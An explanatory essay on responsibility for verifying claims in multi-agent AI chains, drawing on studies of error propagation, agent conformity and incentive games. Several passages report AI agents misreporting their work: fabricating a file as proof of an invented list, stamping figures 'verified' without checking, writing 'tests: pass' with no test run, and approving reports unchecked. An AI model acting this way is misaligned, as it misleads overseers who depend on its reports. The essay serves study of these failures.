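# Who is responsible for checking a claim that passes through a long chain of AI systems

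## What does it mean to be responsible for checking a claim?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as web search, to carry out a task. Developers can connect several agents so that each works on what another has produced. For example, one agent looks up a figure, another calculates with it, and a third writes the result into a report for a person to read. The figure may be wrong, so somebody or something ought to compare it with a source before that person acts on it. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers have asked whose job that is, but they often mean different things by the question.

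### Agents, chains and handoffs

The language model is only one part of an agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes a loop in which the model produces a plan, the surrounding software turns the plan into an action, such as a search or a file edit, and the result returns to the model as new input. An agent's actions can include delegating a task to other agents with little or no human oversight, under the definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

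A chain is a series of agents in which each one works on what an earlier one produced. Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns*, a guide for software architects, describes a law firm that drafts contracts with four agents. The first picks a template, the second adapts the clauses to the negotiated terms, the third reviews the contract against regulations, and the fourth rates its risks. A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another's input. (Microsoft uses the word more narrowly, for an agent transferring control of a task to a more suitable one.) A chain also needs an orchestrator, the agent or program that divides the task, assigns the parts and assembles the results.

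A handoff can lose information. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* that agents pass on summaries and plans so that the next agent doesn't have to go back to everything that came before. In their experiments, a condition that had to be met before any action sometimes became a mere caveat after the handoff, and the final result could still look successful. Some of the customer-facing systems that Reid and colleagues learned about from industry instead pass on the entire original context, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

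Long chains of agents from several companies are not yet the norm. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely deliberately connected agents, with coding tools the main exception. But such chains are technically possible. In a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* blog, Srinivasan describes systems in which a coordinating agent selects specialist agents from other companies during a task, so no human chooses the combination.

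Language models also sometimes produce fluent statements with no basis, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Part of their explanation is that a model can't infer a birthday from other facts about a person. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this initial training. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who optimise for those tests reward guessing. Hallucinations have become less common, according to a press release for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*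 carried by the news agency AAP. Those that remain can still read like correct statements.

### A hospital buys a device

Suppose a published test report gives a medical device a failure rate of 2.0%. A hospital manager asks the hospital's purchasing software whether the device would save money, and an orchestrator divides the question among four agents. The search agent finds the test report but returns a failure rate of 0.2%. The analyst agent computes savings from that figure, the writer agent puts the figure and the savings into a report, and the reviewer agent approves the report. The manager reads it and buys the device. A different company built each agent. These companies are the developers, and the hospital, which puts the system to use, is the deployer.

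Suppose the hospital uses 1,000 of these devices a year, each failure costs $5,000, and its current device fails 1.5% of the time. Failures then cost $75,000 a year. At the mistaken rate of 0.2%, the new device would cut that to $10,000, so the manager reads of a $65,000 saving. At the correct rate of 2.0%, failures would cost $100,000 a year, which is $25,000 more than now. The analyst agent's arithmetic is right, but it starts from the wrong failure rate.

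The analyst agent also had less chance of catching the error than the search agent did. Kalai and colleagues distinguish hallucinations that contradict the user's prompt from those that contradict the training data or the outside world. Similarly, the search agent's 0.2% contradicts a document in its own input, but the analyst agent received only the number, so nothing in its input contradicts it.

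### What counts as checking

Verification means comparing a claim with evidence that does not depend on it. In the hospital's case, that means opening the test report, finding the failure rate and comparing it with 0.2%. This would establish only whether the figure matches the test report. Whether the testers measured the failure rate well is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

A consistency check tests whether a text agrees with itself or with earlier outputs. Suppose the reviewer agent compares the report's summary with its table, and the table with the analyst agent's figures. They all agree because they all come from the same incorrect rate, 0.2%. The check is useful because it would catch a writer agent that changed 0.2% to 0.3%, but it would also flag the correct rate, 2.0%, as a mistake.

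Repeating a claim doesn't verify it either. The figure passes through agents from four companies before it reaches the manager, but only the search agent provides evidence for it. Even when models answer separately, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

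Sometimes an AI system repeats a claim by creating an object, such as a file. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. In mid-2025, one agent invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a suitable name, and agents that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist.

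Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, describe a common design in which one agent makes a claim, a second agent replies that the analysis is correct without looking at anything new, and the software files the reply as evidence and changes the claim's status to "validated". They argue that a step adds support to a claim only if it brings in a new observation or a rule of inference that people have established independently, such as a mathematical derivation. In their classification of software tools, a database query or a sensor can supply observations, and a calculation can transform them. They classify a language model as a generator of propositions, which a system should never treat as observations, however good the model is. By this standard, the reviewer agent's approval adds nothing to the 0.2%.

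That argument rests on stated assumptions rather than an experiment, and it doesn't imply that reviewer agents are useless. A model trained on text about many similar devices might well flag 0.2% as implausibly low. That flag would be useful, but somebody would still have to open the test report to check the figure.

A label can also exist without any review. A companion paper, *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026), sketches a program that accepts an agent's work if the text contains the words "tests: pass". An agent can write those words even if no test took place. Similarly, a field marked "source checked: yes" in the hospital's report would show only that some agent filled it in.

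### Four senses of "responsible"

If someone does open the test report a month after the purchase, they may ask who was responsible. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed in 1968 that "responsible" has several meanings, using a story about a drunken sea captain that Johnson retells in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for his passengers' safety. By getting drunk every night, he was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he maintained that the winter storms were responsible. A court held him legally responsible for the deaths. The first claim is about his job, the next two are about causes, and the last is about the law. One kind of responsibility can exist without another. For example, a sober captain might have lost the ship to the storms and still have had to explain himself.

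Porter, Ryan and colleagues adapted Hart's distinctions to AI systems in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023). *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military human-machine teams, borrows a similar list from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI and rephrases it as plain questions. In the hospital case, we would ask what made this happen, whose duty it was to do something about it, who is answerable for it, and who is liable.

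The error began with the search agent, but the purchase had other causes too. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. By that test, the savings calculation, the reviewer agent's approval and the manager's own decision were all causes. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) use the term "distributed causation" for situations like this, in which no single actor controlled every link.

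If anyone had the job of checking, it was the reviewer agent. Porter and colleagues distinguish between tasks, which an AI system can have, and moral or legal duties, which it cannot have because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. Any duty behind the reviewer agent's task therefore belongs to the people or companies that set the task. Porter and colleagues also say that a reasonable assignment should, among other things, be clear and be something the party who receives it can carry out. "Review the report" is unclear because it leaves open whether the reviewer agent should go back to the source. And if the orchestrator passed on the report without the source and gave the reviewer agent no means of finding it, the reviewer agent could not have verified the claim.

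*What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, lists ways such assignments fail. A responsibility may be assigned to nobody, held by more than one party, or never communicated. The hospital could easily have several of these problems at once. The reviewer agent's developer may assume that the search agent's developer guarantees the figures, while the search agent's developer expects its customers to confirm them. Neither may have told the hospital what it assumes.

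The manager has to answer for the purchase. The hospital's board will ask her why she bought the device, and she will have to give reasons even though she never worked on the figure. Whether she also deserves blame is a separate question, and philosophers disagree about it. Porter and colleagues would ask whether she could have acted differently and could reasonably have foreseen the result.

Liability is accountability that a court or regulator can enforce, and it falls on people and organisations, never on the software. If a failing device injures a patient, the patient may sue the hospital, and the hospital may try to recover the money from one of the developers. A person or organisation can also be liable without being at fault. An employer may have to pay for an employee's wrongs, and Johnson gives the example of a company that is liable for a defective product even though it did everything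 possible to make it safe.

A party that is responsible in one sense may not be responsible in the others. An investigator who traces the 0.2% back to the search agent has found where the error began, but the hospital also needs to know who should have caught it to prevent the next error of this kind.

### When every agent does its job

Only the search agent made a mistake in the hospital's case. The analyst agent's task was to compute savings, and it did so correctly. The writer agent reproduced the figures accurately, and the reviewer agent compared the report with the analysis and found that they agreed. The orchestrator also worked as designed. Romanchuk and Bondar stress that orchestrators coordinate agents but do not verify their output. In their schematic example, the orchestrator treats a task as complete when the output contains the word "COMPLETE", no subtasks remain open and it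 has received at least two confirmations. None of these conditions tests whether the output is true. Reid and colleagues call the wider problem a "task verification gap": the system may test each agent's work against that agent's own instructions, but no agent tests the final output against what the user asked for.

The manager, who sees the report last, can do the checking only while she has time. Romanchuk and Bondar compare the rate at which decisions arrive, G, with the rate at which a person can properly verify them, H. If the manager receives two reports a week, she can open every source herself. If she receives fifty, G is far above H, and she will probably look for the reviewer agent's approval and sign. She still has the authority to approve the purchase but no longer has the capacity to understand what she is approving. Romanchuk and Bondar call a situation where nobody has both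 a "responsibility vacuum". They do not measure where the threshold lies, and it must vary with the difficulty of the decisions. They argue that some threshold exists for any fixed number of human reviewers, while a company can always run more agents.

The hospital could have been misled even if the search agent had made no mistake. Suppose the agent never found the test report and instead correctly copied 0.2% from a reseller's web page on which somebody had misplaced the decimal point. Its task was to find a published failure rate, and it did. Every agent has now followed its instructions, and an engineer who reads the logs will find no failed step, but the hospital has still bought a device that fails ten times as often as its manager believes.

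## What happens to a false claim as AI agents repeat it?

A false claim may become harder to check as agents pass it on, because they rewrite it and calculate with it. It may also look better supported, because more agents have stated it. In the hospital's case, the manager reads about a $65,000 saving rather than a failure rate, in a report that one agent wrote and another approved. Agents also sometimes correct a false claim or leave it out.

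### From a number to a conclusion

Anyone with the test report could check the search agent's 0.2% in a minute. Checking the $65,000 saving takes more work, because the reader would have to undo the analyst agent's calculation to get the failure rate before comparing it with the test report. If the writer agent had written only that the device "would greatly reduce the cost of failures", the reader would have no number to work back from.

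Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured this effect in a chain very similar to the hospital's. A Researcher agent extracted figures from companies' filings with the US financial regulator, and an Analyst calculated changes and ratios. A Writer turned these into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a Reviewer checked the report for consistency. Only the Researcher saw the filings, and each later agent received only the previous agent's text. Singh and Pawar gave this chain 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings with expert answers. After the Researcher finished, a program altered 346 of its figures, two or three for each question. It raised or lowered dollar amounts by 15 to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

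The main example is Boeing's cost of goods sold, which is what the company spent producing the goods it sold. The true figure is $63.1 billion and the false one is $71.2 billion. The Analyst uses the false figure to compute an 8.3% rise from the year before. The Writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions. The Reviewer can't see the filing, so it checks only whether the report is consistent with itself, and approves it. The report now contains a percentage, a trend and a cause that all depend on the false figure.

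Singh and Pawar used two methods to look for the errors in each agent's output. The first was a model judge, GPT-4o, which was told to act as a forensic auditor and flag suspicious claims but had no source to consult. The second was a source lookup, a simple program that compared the numbers in the text with the reference answers and their supporting passages. The table gives the share of the 346 errors that each method detected.

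| Output of | Model judge | Source lookup | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop came at the first handoff, when figures became calculations, and the next largest when calculations became prose. The Reviewer made little difference because it only edited the text. In the final reports, both methods missed 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%).

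The source lookup still found 67.1% of the errors at the last stage, so a reader with the right documents could have caught most of them. Singh and Pawar therefore overstate the problem when they describe the errors in the later text as almost impossible to recover because the original claim no longer exists in a form that anyone could check. The rates count all 346 errors at every stage, so some of the fall in detection may also come from errors that had dropped out of the text.

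A more capable judge helps up to a point. Singh and Pawar had four other models look for errors in the Researcher's output, where errors are easiest to see, and detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 to 87.0% for Qwen3.5. Every model caught false percentages more often than false dollar amounts. Adding 12 points to a percentage often makes it absurd, whereas $71.2 billion is a normal cost for Boeing. A model that judges only by plausibility can't tell a plausible false figure from a true one. A stronger model might remember Boeing's real costs from its training, but it is much less likely to remember the failure rate of a particular medical device.

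The agents in these experiments ran on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are far behind current models, so the exact percentages probably don't describe the chains companies would build today. But the point about plausible figures applies to any model without access to the source.

### Checks at the handoffs and at the end

A handoff check verifies a claim passed from one agent to another before the second agent uses it. Singh and Pawar compared three versions of their chain: one with no checks, one with a check of the final report, and one with a check at each of the three handoffs. When a handoff check found a false figure, it attached a correction for the next agent. The share of planted errors that survived into the final report was 60.7% with no checks, 58.4% with a final check, and 16.2% with handoff checks. The number of reports without any planted errors rose from 26 out of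 140 with no checks to 96 with handoff checks.

The study concludes that the timing of verification matters more than whether anyone verifies at all. But the final check, unlike the handoff checks, could only flag errors, not correct them. No agent revised the report afterward, so the share of false claims that survived could hardly have fallen. A final check that sent the report back to the Analyst might have done much better.

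The checking program also had the reference answers. If the hospital already had the correct failure rate in its software, it wouldn't need a search agent. A real handoff check would have to find the test report and pick out the right number, and it could make mistakes. Singh and Pawar's program wrongly rejected a correct figure only once in 266 interventions, and a check that has to search for its evidence will probably do worse.

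Even though the right answers were available, in 87 of the 266 cases the false figure was removed but the next agent didn't insert the correct one, which left a gap in the report. A model that scored the reports for quality gave those with handoff checks 3.93 out of 5, against 4.44 for those with a final check. The model assessed only internal consistency, so it could rate a fluent report with a false cost figure above a correct report with a gap.

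Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for how many errors survive. They take the share of errors that each handoff check misses, call it the escape probability *s*, and multiply the shares together:

*P*(survival) = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × *s*₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The formula predicts that 10.6% of errors survive, but the measured rate was 16.2%. The paper attributes the difference to numbers that the program failed to match after an agent rounded or reformatted them.

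A deeper problem with the multiplication is that it assumes the second check would catch the same share of the errors the first check missed as it would of all errors. If that were true, the three checks together would have caught about 89% of the errors. They caught 76.9%. The first check alone caught 75.4%, and the other two caught only five more errors between them. All three checks used the same program, and if it couldn't match a figure the first time, it usually couldn't match it later either.

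The escape probabilities for the later checks are also too high. The third check caught 37 of the original 346 errors, or 10.7%, and Singh and Pawar infer that nearly 90% had become unrecoverable by then. But only about 85 of the errors were still in the text when that check ran. The three checks caught about 78%, 74% and 44% of the errors still present when each ran. The late check was therefore still useful, though a bare number is easier to check than a paragraph, which is one argument for checking early.

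### Errors that disappear

In the chain without any checks, the share of planted errors still in the text fell from 96.8% after the Researcher to 92.2% after the Analyst, 65.9% after the Writer and 60.7% in the final report. Some presumably disappeared because a short report can't include every number. Singh and Pawar expect more errors to survive in a chain of six agents without checks, but here the share fell at every step. However, a conclusion based on a false number can remain after the number is dropped. A report that no longer mentions $71.2 billion may still say that Boeing's costs rose sharply, and a program that matches numbers would count the error as gone.

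Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, studied errors that models made on their own. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3. They split each answer into single claims and gave the answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, based on both a comparison with reference facts and a model's judgement. The average score fell between the first agent and the last, from 0.422 to 0.272 in chains of three and from 0.413 to 0.345 in chains of two.

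They also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35.2% of them and weakened another 19.4%, while 21.3% stayed the same and 7.3% got worse. Agents deleted 11.4% of the claims and spoiled or needlessly removed 3.8% that had been correct. This helps explain why factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in the chains of three while the hallucination score improved, since an agent can lower its hallucination score by saying less. A single model that could consult retrieved documents had a worse hallucination score than the chain of three (0.352) but better accuracy (0.815).

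Some of the correction looks real, though the order of the models may explain part of it. In the main runs with chains of three, each model's average score equals the average for its position, so GPT-5.3 seems always to have gone first and Llama 3 last. The improvement in those runs might come from ending with a model that scores better whatever it has read. But Jamshidi and colleagues also tried the three models in all six possible orders. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.418 when it went first and 0.326 or 0.338 when it went last (lower is better), so it did better after reading two earlier answers.

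These chains also made a false claim easier to catch. Each agent received the original question and every earlier answer, and any language model is trained on a great deal of text about photosynthesis. Singh and Pawar's Analyst, by contrast, received one text about one company's accounts and no filing to check it against. The hospital's analyst agent is in the same position.

### Five reports or one

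The support a claim gains when several agents state it depends on where they got it. Suppose the manager initially thinks the claim about the failure rate is as likely to be true as false, which is odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that a report supporting the claim is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, when she reads such a report she should multiply her odds by four, which makes them 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

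If five people investigate separately and all support the claim, she should multiply the odds by 4 for each of them, which gives 1,024 to 1, or a probability of 99.9%. If instead one person investigates and the other four copy the result, the odds stay at 4 to 1. The copies would have appeared whether the claim was true or false, so each one multiplies the odds by 1.

Many real cases would fall in between. Suppose that any agent who investigates supports the claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The first agent investigates, and each of the next four investigates half of the time and copies the first agent otherwise. If the first agent supports the claim, each later agent will also support it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if it is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. The first report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.8/0.2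 = 4, and each later agreement multiplies them by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Starting from even odds, five supporting reports therefore give odds of about 20 to 1. If the later agents investigate only one time in ten, the same five reports give about 5 to 1.

Disagreement would be far more informative than agreement in this example. Only an agent that investigated could disagree, so one dissenting report would count four to one against the claim, however rarely the agents investigate.

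People made this mistake long before they had AI agents. Journalists and intelligence analysts call it circular reporting when information seems to come from several independent sources but really comes from one. In 2009, for example, somebody added the wrong release year, 1991, to the Wikipedia article on a Casio watch, and the BBC repeated it in 2011. Primary sources repeatedly confirmed that the watch came out in 1989, but the error was hard to remove because a respected news organisation had published it. It stayed in the article until at least 2019.

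Failure-First, an AI safety research project, has published an account of the same thing happening among its own agents. The project kept a file of key figures that its agents read and updated over many sessions. The file listed 17,311 test results as graded by models and 220 as ungraded, and it described these figures as verified. The project's human operator then queried the database and found 10,944 graded results and 6,342 ungraded ones, which meant the file had overstated the number of graded results by 58%.

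Agents had updated the "Last verified" date in the file without querying the database, and each new date made the file look more reliable. In at least one case, an agent confirmed the figure by comparing the file with a second document, but that document's figures came from the file, so the comparison only checked that the two were consistent. Checking the total wouldn't have revealed much either, because the two false counts add up to 17,531 and the true ones to 17,286, a difference of only 1.4%.

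Failure-First couldn't establish for certain which session first produced the figure. It also acknowledges that a single case from one project can't show how often such mistakes happen. The case does show that the mistake can happen without false evidence or a malicious agent. The database was available and correct the whole time.

### How agents respond to agreement

An agent that reads five matching reports could ask where they came from, as a person can, but in experiments agents often move towards the answer that other agents give. Reid and colleagues describe two routes to what they call false consensus. Agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake from the start, and agents that start with different answers may adopt the one that seems to be winning.

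To measure the second route, researchers need to know how often an agent would have changed its answer anyway. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 4,900 multiple-choice questions to five agents that all ran on GPT-4o, then analysed 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed. Each agent answered these again under three separate conditions: without seeing the other agents' answers, after seeing the answers, and after seeing both the answers and the reasoning behind them. Agents changed their answer 37% of the time even when they saw nothing new, so a study that counted every change as conformity would greatly overestimate it.

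In 3,277 cases, the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 960 of these cases (29.3%), it switched to another agent's answer after seeing the others' answers. It went from wrong to right 349 times, from right to wrong 295 times, and from one wrong answer to another 316 times. Switching corrected slightly more answers than it spoiled, but the majority answer was right 77.35% of the time whether agents read each other's reasoning or only reconsidered alone.

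In a further test, Hao and colleagues chose the four answers that an agent would see, and the agent was much more likely to be right when more of them were correct. It was right 5.6% of the time when none of the four was correct, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. This behaviour is reasonable if the four answers are independent, but if three are copies of the same answer, the agent is counting that answer three times.

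Explanations also made wrong answers more persuasive. Hao and colleagues took 500 cases in which the agent started with the correct answer and saw a wrong one from one other agent. They presented the wrong answer in four ways and measured how often the agent adopted it.

| Presentation of the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
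| With an assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| With general text that doesn't solve the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| With a plausible but false explanation | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

These rates are much higher than we should expect in ordinary use, because the researchers picked questions on which GPT-4o had already seemed easy to mislead. The two newer models were misled less often, but a plausible false explanation was more persuasive than any other presentation for all three. The explanations were also longer than the other texts, so length may account for part of the effect. Agents in a chain routinely add explanations. Singh and Pawar's Writer attributed Boeing's rising costs to supply chain disruptions because its job was to write a good narrative, and that narrative would make the false figure more convincing to the next reader.

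Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested four open-weight models on seven sets of questions. Agreement among other agents misled models that had been right much more easily than it corrected models that had been wrong, a less favourable balance than Hao and colleagues found. The two studies used different models, and Qu and colleagues simulated the other agents' answers, whereas the 29.3% in Hao and colleagues' study comes from real agents' answers. Neither result is a general rate for agents in a chain.

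Some conditions make agents less likely to conform. *CONCAT* (2026), a paper on assembling teams of agents, summarises earlier studies in which models that were confident in their first answer tended to resist repeated wrong answers, and larger models held on to their judgements better. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found in experiments that a model conformed more to a wrong answer when the agents that agreed on it belonged to its own group than when they belonged to another.

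### When the agent has the evidence

In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent ignores a false claim when it has the evidence that contradicts it. They studied a single handoff, in which one agent sent its answer to a second agent that also received all the evidence it needed, such as the passages that contained the answer. They compared the second agent's answers with and without the message, using five sets of questions and five models as the second agent.

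The second agent could answer 2,667 of the questions correctly from the evidence alone. After reading the message, it got 297 of these wrong (11.1%), and in the worst combination of model and question set it got 32% wrong. In 77 of the 82 cases the researchers examined closely, the second agent had given the same wrong answer as the first. It often cited the correct passage but still adopted the wrong answer.

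Simple remedies did little. On the question set with enough cases for a clear comparison, presenting the message as a tool's unverified output instead of a teammate's answer made no difference. An instruction to prioritize the evidence didn't help, nor did having the second agent answer once before seeing the message. A general warning that the message might be wrong helped a little. Pointing to the exact place of the error helped more, but someone would have to find the error first.

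Removing the messages wouldn't be a good solution either. Correct messages helped agents that would otherwise have failed. When the agent had the evidence, the help and the harm nearly cancelled out across all questions. Some wrong messages also contained useful steps. One sending model often found the right facts but drew the wrong conclusion, and the second agent could use those facts on questions it couldn't have solved alone.

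Gong and colleagues gave their agents perfect evidence and questions with a single correct answer, so the rates may differ in practice. Still, their result shows a limit to what the hospital could gain from better records. A provenance record, which shows where a claim came from and who has handled it, could lead the reviewer agent to the test report, but the agent might then read 2.0% there and still approve 0.2%.

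### When errors grow

When agents exchange answers over several rounds, a claim can come back to the agent that first made it. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, studied six agents, running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, as they answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. In each round, an agent could read what its neighbours had written in the previous one. Jamshidi divided the rate of false claims in the last round by the rate in the first, so a result above one means that false claims became more common.

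Without interference, the result was 0.94, so errors shrank slightly. It was 1.12 when two agents planted matching false claims, and 1.28 when a single agent planted false claims in the first round. It was highest, at 1.45, when Jamshidi corrupted the verifier, the component meant to check claims, so that it tended to accept false ones. The three attacks can't be compared exactly because they involved different numbers of false claims, and the corrupted verifier had the most. But the corrupted verifier was the only attack in which agents adopted more false claims in the second round than in the first.

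How the agents were connected also mattered. Under attack, errors grew by 18% when each agent exchanged answers only with its neighbours in a ring, by 37% when every agent could read every other, and by 45% when a few well-connected agents passed on most of the information. A ring resembles a chain because a false claim has few paths to follow in either. The 45% result is a concern for systems with an orchestrator, which can repeat a false claim to all the other agents at once.

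Some of Jamshidi's tables are inconsistent with each other. For runs without interference, the false claim rate is 1.8% in one table and 0.6% in another, and the growth figure is 0.94 in one and 1.00 in another. It is therefore unclear whether errors shrink or stay level in normal operation. The growth figures under attack are more consistent across the tables.

Even when errors grew, the group could be more accurate than an agent working alone. In Jamshidi's comparison of methods, 13.1% of a single agent's claims were false, compared with 11.8% for the six agents without a defence. Jamshidi then tried three defences separately: giving less weight to unreliable agents, shutting them out, and verifying claims against outside evidence. Verification helped most, reducing the rate to 8.9%.

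## Do AI agents check less when another agent could do it?

Every agent in a chain could check a claim, but each may leave the job to another. In experiments, teams of agents often checked their work less than the same model did alone. When people in a group each do less about a problem because others could deal with it, psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. It is less clear whether agents check less for the same reason, since an agent in a team usually also has narrower instructions than one given the whole task.

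### What bystanders do

In 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms. A recording then made it seem that one of the other students was having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of the students who believed nobody else could hear it went for help, compared with 31% of those who believed four others could hear it too.

A victim is not necessarily worse off with more witnesses. If five real bystanders each had a 31% chance of helping, independently of the others, the chance that at least one helped would be 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, almost the same as with one bystander.

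Later experiments found that the victim can be better off with more bystanders. Campos-Mercade (2021), in *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect*, tested groups of different sizes in a game where people could wait to see whether somebody else would help. Individuals in larger groups helped later and less often, but the person in need got help sooner and more often. Campos-Mercade could explain this by assuming that some people are altruistic and others selfish, since a larger group is more likely to include an altruist. In the money-giving games reported in *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?*, people also gave less often when bystanders were present, but the recipient still ended up better off. For a chain of agents, we therefore need to ask both whether each agent checks less and whether the claim is less likely to be checked at all.

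### The volunteer's dilemma

The volunteer's dilemma is a game in which everybody benefits if at least one player makes a small sacrifice. Suppose N agents have the hospital's 0.2% figure and any of them could open the test report. An agent that checks gives up *c*, and every agent gains *b* if at least one checks, where *b* is greater than *c*. The agents choose at the same time, without knowing what the others will do.

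A single agent would always check. With more agents, the game has an equilibrium in which each one checks with the same probability, and that probability makes an agent indifferent between checking and not checking. Let *q* be the probability that an agent doesn't check. An agent that checks gets *b* − *c*. An agent that doesn't check gets *b* unless all the others also fail to check, which happens with probability *q*^(N−1). Therefore:

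*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(N−1)), so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(N−1))

*P*(nobody checks) = *q*^N = (*c*/*b*)^(N/(N−1))

If checking costs a fifth of the benefit, the results are:

| Number of agents | Chance that a given agent checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

The chance that no agent checks grows with the number of agents, approaching 20% in very large groups, because each agent cuts back on checking by more than the extra agents make up for. Reducing the burden of checking lowers this chance a lot, to 1.3% for ten agents if the burden is only a fiftieth of the benefit.

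But agents in a chain act one after another, which can change the result. Suppose each agent can see whether an earlier one has checked. If none has, the last agent will check, because *b* is greater than *c*. Every earlier agent can predict this and leave the job to the last one. The figure always gets checked, but only at the end, after the other agents have built on it. By then it may also be harder to check, as Singh and Pawar found with their company reports.

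The last agent also needs an accurate record of what has been checked and a way to check the claim itself. If the hospital's report contains a false "source checked: yes", the reviewer agent will assume the source has been checked. If nobody passed on the test report, finding it may take more effort than it is worth to the reviewer agent. The earlier agents might still rely on the reviewer agent to check, so nobody would check the claim.

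### Do agents respond to costs and rewards?

A language model has no obvious interest in avoiding work, but checks take time and computing power, and developers may reward an agent only for its own part of a task. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested how models respond to such incentives. An agent in his game could answer its own question for a reward, or give up that reward and pay to discover a hidden danger in another agent's task. It could then post a warning.

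In one version with two agents, Malenfant varied how much of the team's reward went to the agent deciding whether to check. The check always benefited the team, but that agent gained from it only if its share was greater than 0.35 plus the cost of the check. At a cost of 0.10, it needed more than 45% of the reward. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 always checked when their share was just above the threshold. Just below it, GPT-5.6 Sol never checked and Claude Opus 4.8 checked 14.8% of the time.

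Fable 5, another Anthropic model, checked in 97.9% of the decisions where checking would leave it worse off. It understood the payoffs, and in some of its explanations it put the other agent's safety ahead of its own reward. But in a version where both agents made their own decisions, Fable 5 checked 55.6% of the time when checking did not directly reduce its payoff, and 5.6% of the time when checking reduced it by 0.15. A model may therefore check diligently in one setting but not in another. The agents knew the exact payoffs, which agents at work rarely do, so the game shows that models can respond to such incentives, but not how often they neglect checks in practice.

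### Teams that did worse than one agent

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with a single agent on ten consulting proposals and two software projects in which a business goal conflicted with ethical behaviour. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent's proposals scored 2.92 points higher than the teams' on a seven-point ethics scale. Excluding refusals, which received high ethics scores, reduced the difference to 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

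In one of the software projects, a team of agents had to build a program that recommends news articles. One agent wrote in the documentation that the program would minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. Of the 50 articles the program recommended, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent's program. Any agent could have noticed the problem by running the finished program and looking at the list. The teams did have reviewers, but Shen and colleagues found that they tended to run existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

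The difference between teams and single agents depended on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the difference nearly disappeared on the consulting tasks and one of the software projects but remained on the news recommender. Shen and colleagues found no such gap overall with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone.

An overlapping group of researchers then looked for the cause in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). They gave the two software projects to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders. The manager divided the project into eight parts and gave one to each coder. All nine agents ran on the same model and could open the same files, but the coders couldn't message each other. The researchers tested five Anthropic models and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

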